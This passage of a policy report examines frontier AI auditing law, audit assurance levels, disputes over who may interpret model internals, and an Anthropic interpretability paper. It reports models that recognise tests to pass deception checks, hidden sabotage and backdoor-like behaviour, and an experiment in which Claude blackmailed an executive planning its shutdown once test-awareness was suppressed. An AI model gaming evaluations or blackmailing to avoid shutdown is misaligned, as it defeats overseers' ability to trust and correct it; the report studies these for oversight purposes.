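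Rep. Trahan's office (2026) says in its summary that the bill would require developers to publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers could redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or the methods they use to prevent risks. They would also report critical safety incidents to the under secretary, and state attorneys general could opt in to receive those incident reports.

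Violations would cost up to $1 million each per day. For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% is

0.03 × $20 billion = $600 million

which equals 600 days of the American penalty for a single violation. A rich company might therefore accept the American penalty for a few weeks to avoid delaying a release. The bill has a stronger sanction, since the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development. But this would require an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

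Even supporters of the bill see a gap between the fine and the suspension. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organizations, praised the bill but asked for more ways to make companies fix weaknesses in their safety measures before a catastrophe is imminent. Most findings that evaluators report would probably fall into the gap between the two penalties. For example, a sign of hidden deception may justify further tests without showing that a catastrophe is imminent.

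| Instrument | Who may examine a model | Who chooses the examiner | What becomes public | Sanctions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission or experts it appoints | The Commission | The Commission has to protect confidential information | Fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction, withdrawal or recall | Fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Qualified independent evaluators | The developer | Admitted evaluators of released models may publish, normally within 30 business days | No fines of its own | Published July 2025; voluntary |
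| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No right of access for outside researchers | No outside examiner required | Developers' safety plans, with redactions | Fines | In force January 1, 2026 (California) and January 1, 2027 (New York) |
| FRONTIER bill, July version | Independent verification organizations | Government decides who qualifies | Developers' transparency reports, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation per day; suspension for imminent catastrophic risk | Not enacted |

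The bill could also prevent states from going further, because its Section 9(b) would bar new state obligations on AI developers in third-party auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A single federal audit rule would spare companies from satisfying several sets of auditors, but a weak one would do much more harm because no state could correct it.

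On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would leave stricter state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might proceed without him.

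Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but the full text of the revision was still unpublished at the end of November. Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January lapse and must be reintroduced. The next House will have a Democratic majority, which improves the prospects of Trahan's version, but the bill would still need the Senate's approval and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

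For now, the main federal commitment to outside auditing is voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". A company that dismissed its auditor would break a public promise and could be embarrassed, but it would not be fined. The government also has a framework for testing frontier models but has not published it, so outsiders can't tell whether it is stricter than the accord.

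### How much an audit can establish

A law that requires an audit must also specify how thorough the audit has to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves. Unlike the access levels of Charnock and colleagues, they also cover the company's computing hardware, records and decisions.

| Level | Time | Typical access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
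|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, chain of thought, logits, switchable filters, some internal information | Intentional concealment; differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Gray-box access, samples of logs and training data, decision records, staff interviews | Undisclosed models or training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
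| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer says it tests every model for sabotage before letting its own staff use it. At AAL-1, the auditor reads the policy, interviews a few key people and tests the model the company supplies. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats some of the company's tests and uses decision records and interviews to check whether testing comes before use. These extra checks would reveal that staff routinely ignore the policy, but they would not reveal a model that nobody told the auditor about.

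At AAL-3, the auditor can compare the company's list of models with continuous records of its computing use, which should expose a large training run missing from the list. At AAL-4, the auditor no longer assumes the records are genuine and checks the hardware that produced them. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but even the higher ones are small for companies that spend billions. The smaller contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's plan for a common fund, $9.5 million, would pay for about nine audits at $1 million each.

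The levels extend beyond the model because an auditor's correct conclusions about one model may not hold for the whole company. Auditors who test a well-protected public chatbot learn little about an internal version that has fewer safeguards and permission to change the company's code. The company can also change the public product after the audit by adding a tool or loosening a filter. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that auditors state the conditions on which their conclusions depend, and that the conclusions lapse when those conditions no longer hold. A law that required only one audit before each release would leave much of the company's internal use and later changes unaudited.

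In December 2025, outside evaluators had far less access than most of these levels require. Most had only the same access as ordinary customers, and a select few got early or privileged access. Some government institutes had tested deeper access, including chain of thought and internal documents, but gray-box and white-box access remained "highly limited". Companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators assess the new version. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at AAL-1, so the best practice of the time had reached only the lowest of the four levels.

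It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. If significant investment began soon, AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 later that year. If legislators required AAL-3 now, nobody could carry out the audits, but if they wrote AAL-1 into law, it might remain the standard long after better audits became possible. A regulator with the power to raise the required level over time could avoid both problems.

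Many of the proposal's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would gain work from mandatory audits. But they openly acknowledge that the lower levels can establish little. They also want government purchasing rules and insurers to encourage audits, which could help while Congress remains undecided.

### Where compulsory audits could fail

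Regulators may not know enough to use the powers they receive. Governments struggle to hire and keep people who understand the newest models, and companies can pay them much more. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore prefers private auditors whom governments accredit and supervise. Fathom supports the FRONTIER bill for a similar reason, since competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress, and the government could revoke the license of any that did poor work.

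This only somewhat reduces the expertise a regulator needs. To revoke a license fairly, officials have to distinguish a careless audit from a careful one that missed something, and they shouldn't have to wait for a catastrophe to find out. The supervision of financial auditors offers a possible solution. In the United States, a separate nonprofit board inspects auditors' work and can bar them from practicing, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an equivalent for AI. Such a board would still have to recruit from the same few dozen organizations that do the evaluations.

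Mandatory audits can also turn into box-ticking. If a law required a model to score below some threshold on a test for deception, a model that recognized the test could pass, and the developer would have complied. Financial auditors have similarly followed their procedures while missing deeper problems. The FRONTIER bill is meant to avoid this by requiring, in Fathom's words, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk" without prescribing a method. But a vague standard gives a lenient auditor more room to approve a doubtful model. A law could leave the method open and still require auditors to explain why they expect their results to hold outside the test. Where a model might recognize the test, auditors might need evidence from model internals or from records of real use.

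Government testing can be as secret as company testing. British and American government institutes found problems before release that developers then fixed, so private findings can make models safer. But officials may have to protect a company's secrets, and a government that wants to attract AI companies, or that uses a model in its military, may not want to publicize the model's flaws. Under the FRONTIER bill, the incident reports would go to officials, while the public would rely on documents that developers wrote and could redact. Legislators could require every examiner to publish its conclusion and, as SecureBio does, to disclose the access it had and the effect of any redactions.

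Even when the law requires an audit, the company may still choose and pay the auditor, who then has the same reasons to be lenient as an evaluator under a voluntary contract. The legal duty might make this worse, because a company that needs a certificate has more to lose from a strict auditor than one that only wants advice. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. It requires payment from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above, so the company could still pay for an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit. Legislators could instead follow the OCC's example and have a regulator collect the fee and assign the auditor.

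## The case that disputes over access hide the question of whose claims count

Suppose a regulator assigns an auditor to an AI company and gives the auditor full access to a model's activations. The auditor concludes that the model hides some of its abilities during tests. The company's researchers examine the same activations and disagree. The rules on access may not establish whose conclusion the regulator should act on, or whether the company must delay a release in the meantime. Some critics think disputes over access make this problem easy to overlook.

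### The displacement argument

The argument describes how such disputes tend to develop:

1. One party controls something scarce that other people want to understand.
2. The people it excludes demand access.
3. The controlling party admits some of them, or somebody breaks its control.
4. Most people then regard the dispute as over.
5. Nobody has decided who may interpret the object, what standard an interpretation has to meet, or what anyone must do about it.

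The weak version of the argument is only that giving researchers access doesn't settle whose claims count, which is hard to deny. The strong version is that fighting over access makes people less likely to settle that question, because the fight takes up their attention and gaining access looks like a victory. The strong version is an empirical claim, so it needs evidence. boyd (2026), in *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)*, introduces a paper with a similar concern, subtitled "Avoiding Decoys in Pursuit of Accountability".

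Both versions depend on the fact that a person can have access without influence, or influence without access:

| | Others must answer the claim | Others can ignore the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Deep access | A bank examiner who can order the bank to change its practices | An evaluator whose report the developer reads and files away |
| Little or no access | A judge who rules on a skeleton's ancestry after reading experts' reports | A person refused a loan who says the bank's software got their income wrong |

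### The Dead Sea Scrolls

In 1947 a Bedouin shepherd found the first of the Dead Sea Scrolls, a collection of more than 800 Jewish manuscripts about two thousand years old. Hodson (1993), in *Freeing the Dead Sea Scrolls*, recounts that Jordan's government later gave a group of scholars exclusive rights to publish them. Israel captured the scrolls in 1967 and kept the arrangement. By autumn 1991, at least 20% of the texts were still unpublished, and the editors refused other scholars' requests to see them. Some editors left their texts to their students when they died, according to Schiffman (1994), in *Scholars, Scrolls and Scandals*.

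The monopoly ended that September. Two scholars in Cincinnati used a computer to reconstruct hidden texts from a concordance, an index that lists words with their surrounding text, and published the result. Then the Huntington Library in California, where Hodson was a curator, opened its photographs of the scrolls to all researchers.

Israel's antiquities authority widened access in response but tried to control who could publish the texts. The Los Angeles Times article *Israelis Grant Wider Access to Dead Sea Scrolls* quotes the chief editor saying the authority still had its own scholars "to protect". In November the authority stopped requiring scholars to promise not to publish, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Israeli Scholars Drop Restriction on Scrolls Access*. Under that requirement, scholars could have looked at a text but not published the evidence for their reading of it.

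With access to the whole collection of scrolls, Schiffman could test more than twenty years of theories, and his students could write dissertations without worrying that some unpublished text would disprove them. But access didn't give everyone the skill to interpret the scrolls. Hodson describes callers who asked the Huntington for a copy and said they would prefer the King James version.

Schiffman complained in 1994 that neither scholars nor the public had yet recognized the scrolls' Jewish character. In his account, opinion had started to shift well before the release. In 1977 Yigael Yadin published the Temple Scroll, a long text about Jewish law, with a commentary in Hebrew, and New Testament scholars found that they needed experts in Jewish law to explain it. Those experts therefore gained influence while the editors still controlled most of the unpublished texts.

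The release also left open who could publish a reconstructed text. Elisha Qimron, who had spent years piecing one together, sued the editor Hershel Shanks for printing it without permission. Qimron won, and Israel's Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2000.

This history is evidence for the weak version of the argument and against the strong one. Throughout the fight over access, scholars argued about what the scrolls meant, and the release gave them more evidence. Nobody had to appoint an official interpreter, because no urgent decision depended on the answer.

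A decision about releasing an AI model may depend on what its internals mean, and it can't wait decades for scholars to agree. A company may also replace the model within months, whereas the scrolls stay the same. A copy of a model's weights could also endanger people, unlike photographs of a scroll.

### Kennewick Man

In July 1996, a nearly complete skeleton was found in shallow water near Kennewick, Washington. James Chatters, the archaeologist who first examined it, thought the man was a settler of European descent, but radiocarbon dating showed that he had lived more than 8,000 years ago. Five tribes requested the remains for reburial under a federal law on the return of Native American remains. The Army Corps of Engineers, which manages the land, planned to hand them over. A group of scientists sued to stop the return so they could study the bones.

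A federal appeals court ruled for the scientists in 2004. The law covered only Native American remains, and the judges saw too little evidence that the skeleton was related to any existing tribe. They considered the tribes' oral histories too vague and unreliable to establish a relationship. Claims about the shape of the skull carried more weight, and *The ancestry and affiliations of Kennewick Man* (Rasmussen, Sikora and colleagues, 2015) describes them as important to the courts' decisions. The studies that followed concluded that Kennewick Man most resembled Polynesians and the Ainu of Japan, and that he descended from a separate, earlier migration.

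Rasmussen and colleagues then sequenced DNA from 200 milligrams of a hand bone. They found that Kennewick Man was closer to modern Native Americans than to any other population. They also tested whether particular living people could descend directly from his population without any later mixing. For each person they calculated

2 × log[L(c₁ > 0) ÷ L(c₁ = 0)]

where L is the likelihood of the genetic data and c₁ is zero if the person descends directly. Lower values mean less evidence against direct descent. Two members of the Colville, one of the five tribes, scored 3.9 and 19.4. Four people from other Native American groups scored between 424 and 808. The test still rejected direct descent for the Colville, but only very weakly, and some later mixing with neighboring groups could explain that.

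The skull evidence proved unreliable. Rasmussen and colleagues reanalyzed a large collection of skull measurements and found that people within one population vary too much for anyone to assign a single skull to a population with confidence. The same method often matches the Arikara of North Dakota most closely with Polynesians.

Discover's *Kennewick Man's Genome Reignites Decades-Old Cultural Dispute* quotes Jim Boyd, the Colville chairman, as saying, "We are not surprised by the findings." The tribes had claimed Kennewick Man as an ancestor for almost twenty years, but their claim gained scientific weight only when geneticists supported it.

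Even so, the case gives reasons to doubt that access is a distraction. If the tribes had reburied the skeleton in the 1990s, nobody could have sequenced its genome. The DNA evidence took so long partly because several earlier attempts to recover DNA had failed. And contrary to the displacement argument, the fight over access led to a ruling on ancestry, because the judges had to settle that question to decide who got the bones. They relied partly on a method that could not support their conclusion.

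Rasmussen and colleagues had genetic data from too few tribes to say which living group was closest to Kennewick Man. DNA also could not determine whether ancestry should decide what happens to a skeleton. Congress ordered the remains' return in 2016, and the tribes reburied them in February 2017.

The Colville, the only one of the five tribes to provide DNA, also gained some control over access. They let other scientists use the data only to check the finding about the tribe's ancestry. Nature News' *Ancient American genome rekindles legal row* (2015) reports that many scientists were by then inviting Native Americans to take part in their research.

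The legal question about Kennewick Man under the statute was fairly precise, and geneticists had a well-tested way to answer it with a genome test. AI researchers have no equivalent test when they disagree about, for example, whether a probe has detected deception. Another difference is that the tribes opposed the study, whereas people affected by AI systems often want more scrutiny.

### Meta's 2020 election research

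Meta's research on the 2020 American election comes closer to the situation in AI, because the company controlled both the system and the data. Seventeen outside academics worked with Meta's staff to study how Facebook and Instagram affected people's politics. Michael Wagner, a professor of journalism, observed the project for three years, including more than 500 hours of meetings. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but should not be a model for future work, because the academics had "independence by permission".

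Wagner described who controlled what in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*:

| Part of the research | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| Money | Meta paid for the study, but the academics accepted no payment |
| Experiments | The academics designed them, but Meta ruled out inventing new features to test |
| Raw data on individual users | Meta |
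| Methods and the papers' conclusions | The academics |
| Order of publication | Both sides agreed, with Meta guiding the choice |
| Privacy and legal objections | Meta could refuse |
| Public statements | Each side made its own |

The academics had a lot of control over their conclusions, but they couldn't always find out what research was possible. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but probably wouldn't volunteer what they knew. One team asked for network data, which shows who follows whom, and understood Meta to have refused. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was evasion or a misunderstanding.

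The first four papers appeared in July 2023. Meta's researchers had recommended finishing these first and had expected them to show the smallest effects. Wagner points out that the recommendation had an innocent explanation, since experiments were the quickest part of the project to analyze. But because these papers came out first, early headlines suggested Facebook wasn't to blame for polarization.

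Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence". Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, counted the word "independent" 18 times in the press release. Nick Clegg, then a Meta executive, said the studies added to evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" don't cause harmful polarization. Wagner thought Clegg's statement went beyond the results, and said nobody serious had claimed that social media was the only cause. The journal *Science* also objected to the statement. The academics had persuaded Meta not to release it before the papers came out, but they could not change its content.

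Researchers outside the project later found a more serious problem. One of the papers had compared Facebook's normal feed, which an algorithm sorts, with a feed in chronological order. The algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the earlier paper had not reported 63 emergency changes Meta made to its algorithm during the experiment to limit misinformation after the election. Using another dataset from Meta, they estimated that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy news had fallen by about 24%.

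A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The algorithmic feed contained 59.1% as much untrustworthy content as the chronological one. If the emergency changes had cut its share by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them the figure would have been

59.1% ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78%

so the normal algorithm would have reduced untrustworthy content by about 22% rather than 41%. The true effect could be quite different, because the two datasets define untrustworthy content differently and the changes did not cover the whole experiment. A surge in election misinformation could also have affected the estimate.

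The objection counted enough that the original authors had to answer it. They replied that their conclusions still stood but agreed that readers should not apply the result to algorithms Facebook used at other times. The original paper had also included a general warning to this effect. Wagner told the editor of *Science* that the researchers hadn't widely discussed the changes, although Facebook had announced them publicly. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Meta said it had been forthcoming.

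This case supports the displacement argument best of the three. Meta gave qualified researchers access and let them write their own conclusions, but it still controlled what it told them and how it presented their work. But the critics needed data too. Bagchi and colleagues relied on a collection that Facebook had not updated since 2022, and Tech Policy Press's *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* criticizes the lack of a comparable partnership to study the 2024 election.

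AI evaluators can repeat a test because a developer can give them a fixed version of a model and prove that it hasn't changed, whereas the academics studying Meta could not rerun the 2020 election. But an AI developer may be waiting for evaluators' approval to release a product, which Meta was not. That gives the developer a stronger reason than Meta had to influence what evaluators conclude and how the public hears about it.

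### Who gets to explain a model

In *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, Haley Moller applies a similar argument to interpretability. In her view, interpretability research helps determine "who is authorized to explain" a model, as well as how the model works. She also writes about whose interests the explanations serve. The page where Anthropic presents its research on emotion concepts in Claude, for example, has a "Try Claude" button at the top.

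She separates two arguments that such research often combines. Suppose a developer finds a direction in a model's activations that becomes stronger when the model is about to cheat, and that suppressing it reduces cheating. The scientific argument is that this direction affects cheating. The institutional argument is that the developer understands its model well enough for the public to trust it. The second doesn't follow from the first, because the model might also cheat for reasons unrelated to that direction, and the developer might not know how often a detector based on it fails.

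Moller sees the same pattern in a whole research program. Anthropic showed that a model can keep a hidden behavior through safety training, then developed probes to detect such behavior. If the worst dangers can't be detected without access to a model's internals, the people who have that access become indispensable. Apollo Research's argument for white-box access has much the same structure, even though Apollo is an outside evaluator. Moller accepts that research normally develops this way and says the pattern does not disprove the science.

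She also distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it, citing the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas. A bank could learn exactly which internal features led its model to reject a loan application without learning whether it should use those features or a model at all. An explanation may still make the decision seem more acceptable.

Salvaggio (2025), in *The Black Box Myth*, argues that fascination with model internals diverts attention from things companies already know. Although nobody can fully trace how a model's weights produce an answer, a company can disclose its training data, its standing instructions to the model, its criteria for selecting data and how it filters users' text. Salvaggio calls these "design decisions" and says that withholding them is a policy choice. He recalls that earlier activists wanted to know what banks were using to automate loan decisions,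 which did not require understanding individual neurons.

Others make the same distinction. *When the Black Box Problem Becomes the Default Message*, a post on LessWrong, describes a 2026 talk in which Alondra Nelson argued that the AI industry blurs what is unknowable with what companies choose to withhold. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, suggests different responses to different kinds of opacity: companies can disclose part of a complex system, experts can interpret a system for readers who lack expertise, and somebody should check whether a company's reasons hold up when it keeps something secret on purpose.

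Salvaggio is right about the distinction but overstates how much is already known. He says that models follow statistical patterns and that "we know how LLMs work". But a developer can know that a model predicts text without knowing whether it will behave differently when it recognizes a test. Activations and training data also both matter. When an early Claude model answered an English prompt in Russian, its activations suggested what had gone wrong, and the training data confirmed it.

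His criticism also fits the displacement argument only partly. He asks for outside-the-box access instead of white-box access, which would change what outsiders can see, but a company could publish every document he wants and still ignore what people find in them.

### What affected people can contribute

People affected by an AI system rarely take part in arguments about access to its internals, but they may have information that an auditor lacks. For example, a bank's model might treat a fruit picker's three months of wages as a full year's income because the loan application has no field for seasonal work. An auditor might examine the activations, find no sign that the model uses the applicant's race, and report that the model passed. The fruit picker can identify the income error from the rejection letter without any technical knowledge.

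Affected people can also tell auditors which harms to look for. They have a stake in deciding how many mistaken rejections are acceptable, and expertise in neural networks gives no special authority on that question. But their experience does not make them experts on a model's internals. If the fruit picker said the model contained a representation of contempt for farm workers, the claim would need the same evidence as anyone else's.

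For their 2022 paper *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deb Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in algorithm auditing and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommend, among other things, that audits directly involve the people most likely to be harmed, that people be told when an algorithm makes decisions about them, and that auditors disclose key findings so others can review them.

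Notification matters because people can't contest a decision if they don't know that software made it. But involving affected people could become another form of access without influence. If an auditor invites the fruit picker to a workshop and then uses the same checklist as before, the invitation has not changed the audit. Requiring the auditor to answer specific complaints in the report, including those it rejects, would help more.

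### Why outsiders have to trust someone

Most people will never examine a model's activations, and few could interpret them, but people can still have good reasons to believe claims about activations. The philosopher John Hardwig explained why in his 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence*. If A has good reasons to believe that B has good reasons to believe a claim, then A has good reasons to believe it too, even without B's evidence. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone, so each had to trust the others. Hardwig argued that deferring to experts can be more rational than refusing to rely on them.

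Hardwig's principle depends on the reader having good reasons to trust the expert. Readers of a physics paper may know that another laboratory could repeat the experiment. But someone who reads that a closed model showed unverbalized evaluation awareness in 6.5% of turns usually has only the developer's word that the measurement is sound.

A second opinion can help people who will never see the evidence, if it is reasonably independent. Suppose an outsider gives a model a 50% chance of being free of hidden sabotage. The developer would report a clean result 95% of the time if the model were clean and 60% of the time if it weren't. A clean report from the developer therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, and raises the chance to 61%. Suppose an independent evaluator would report a clean result 90% of the time if the model were clean and 20% of the time if it weren't. A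 clean report from that evaluator multiplies the odds by another 4.5 and raises the chance to about 88%. If the evaluator repeats the developer's analysis and would miss the same problems, the chance stays close to 61%.

Access for a few people can give many others better reasons for their beliefs, so the questions of access and whose claims count are more closely connected than the displacement argument suggests. But the benefit depends on how freely those few work and what they can report. "Independence by permission" weakens that benefit even when every published result is true, because readers can't tell what the researchers never learned.

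### Replies to the argument

Defenders of the focus on access reply that without access there would be no informed claims to weigh. The historical cases give this reply a lot of support. The outside academics could not have run their experiments without Meta, and only someone with a piece of Kennewick Man's bone could sequence his genome. Similarly, companies that have to answer outsiders' claims about model internals will have few claims to answer if no outsider can study those internals.

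The reply is a sound argument against giving up on access, but it doesn't show that access should come before everything else. Before testing starts, an evaluator and a developer can agree on what result would delay a release and who will decide if they disagree. Bagchi and colleagues note that the academics registered their plans for the Facebook experiment in advance, while platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. An agreement on model testing could have the evaluator register its test plans and the developer register changes to the model.

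A second objection is that evidence should count regardless of who offers it, so asking whose claims count is the wrong question. This is the right standard for judging evidence, and it would help outsiders, since a developer would have to take a sound finding from an ordinary subscriber as seriously as one from its own staff. But people have to decide what qualifies as evidence and who bears the burden of proof. In the Kennewick case, the judges gave weight to skull measurements but little to oral history, and the tribes lost. An auditor's verdict on a model can likewise depend on whether the auditor presumes the model is safe.

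As Moller agrees, a company with a commercial motive can still describe its model's internals correctly. Critics without such a motive can also be wrong. Motive is more useful for identifying what might be missing. A reader who knows that a developer benefits from reassuring results can ask whether it ran other tests, which ones it left out, and whether anyone else has repeated the work.

Moller's account also has a weakness on this point. Anthropic looks competent when it reports that it can control a behavior, but it also looks candid, and its access to the internals looks indispensable, when it reports that inhibiting evaluation awareness made a model misbehave more. If good and bad results both serve the company's interests, readers can't use those interests to decide which results to doubt, so somebody has to check the measurements.

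## Whether outsiders can check a developer's claims about model internals

Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) describes a small, changing set of unspoken words in the activations of the company's Claude models. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the models can report these words and reason with them, while most other processing happens without them. They compare this to the difference between what people are aware of and what their brains do unnoticed.

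Claude is a closed model, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements on it without Anthropic's help. They can still assess the method, which Anthropic published, and try it on other models. Anthropic invited seven researchers to comment, and one of them tried the method on an open-weight model.

### How the Jacobian lens works

A fixed table of weights converts the activations from a language model's last layer into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The Jacobian lens estimates which words an activation in an earlier layer makes the model more likely to produce, next or later in the text.

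A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Each entry shows how much one number in the last layer changes when one number in an earlier layer rises slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables over a thousand prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(last layer, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation in layer ℓ at token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. On a single prompt, a concept may affect the output in some unusual way. The average keeps only what the concept generally disposes the model to say. To read an activation h, the researchers calculate

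lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(ℓ) × h))

where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into percentages.

Take a toy model whose activations contain two numbers and whose vocabulary contains two words. In the last layer, the first number is the score for "spider" and the second is the score for "ant". In a middle layer, the activation is (1, 2). On one prompt, each of these numbers affects only its counterpart in the last layer, one for one. On another prompt, raising the second number by 1 also raises the score for "spider" by 2. The average of that extra effect is 1, so the lens gives

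spider: (1 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 3

ant: (0 × 1) + (1 × 2) = 2

Without the rescaling, softmax turns these scores into 73% for "spider" and 27% for "ant". An older method, the logit lens, applies W directly to the middle layer. It would give "spider" a score of 1 and "ant" a score of 2, which would put "ant" first.

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in a layer's activations. The "J-space" is the set of activations formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The part of a real activation that lies in the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation and has recognizable content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers.

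### Swapping and removing the words

One of the prompts reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained. When they swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

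They repeated this on 50 questions that also require an unspoken intermediate step. The swap produced the matching answer on 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These results leave open whether the J-space is special, since swapping any good representation of a spider might work. To test this, the researchers built representations of the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each representation into its J-space part, which typically explained 10% to 15% of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the much larger remainder changed it on 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the J-space part fixed, so that later layers couldn't rebuild the concept there, the answer changed on 6%. This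 is strong evidence about causes, because the researchers compared interventions on two parts of the same representation.

In another test, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, which showed that it could do so without the word "Spanish" in its activations.

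The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every token, except those for words the model was about to say. The most aggressive version of this removal cut accuracy on the two-step questions to nearly zero, but barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Accuracy on math problems fell much less when the model could write out its working.

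Other results were weaker. The researchers tested whether a single swap, such as "France" for "China", would carry over to questions about the capital, the language and the continent. Across countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It often failed for number words, perhaps because the model stores small numbers in a form the lens can't read.

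The most important result for safety is about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a well-known test, an AI assistant reads emails showing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The model blackmailed the executive in none of 180 runs. After the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark", it did so in 13. The share of runs in which it wrote that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%.

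### How Anthropic arranged outside judgment

Anthropic, not a journal editor, chose the commentators and published their views as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory that inspired the original paper. Patrick Butlin, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long work at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status, and Derek Shiller was about to join the organization. Neel Nanda leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's competitors.

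The commentators describe reading drafts, and Dehaene and Naccache also describe several rounds of discussion with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey in late May and early June. None of the seven describes examining Claude's activations. When they had a new question about Claude, Anthropic's staff ran the experiment.

In Dehaene and Naccache's theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a "global workspace" that makes it available to the brain's many specialized unconscious processes. They call Anthropic's paper "a landmark in consciousness research", but their first draft listed several gaps. Anthropic was still revising the paper, partly in response to their queries, and Dehaene and Naccache italicized what they learned after that draft so readers can see which evidence came later.

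One gap concerned ignition, the theory's term for how something a person sees at the threshold of awareness tends either to enter the workspace fully or to fade, with little in between. The paper later included a test in which Anthropic blended the inputs for two country names in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the activations roughly followed the proportions. From about 38% of the way through the model, they settled close to one country or the other.

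Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 active words was a lot compared with the three or four items people can hold in working memory. In later tests with lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words Claude had read were present at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. But when the list was 80 animals, the lens showed nearly all of them after Claude had read only a few, which suggests that Claude was representing the category rather than 80 separate items.

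In a third test, borrowed from psychology, Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was then asked either to name the implied country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the earlier workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name France when asked for the implied country, but made it about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different one.

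Dehaene and Naccache's claims counted by this report's definition, because Anthropic answered them with new experiments. They could not demand a reply, but Anthropic had asked for their opinion and was able to run the experiments. The new results mostly strengthened Anthropic's case. There is no sign that Anthropic left out less favorable results, but the commentators depended on it to run the tests and report the findings.

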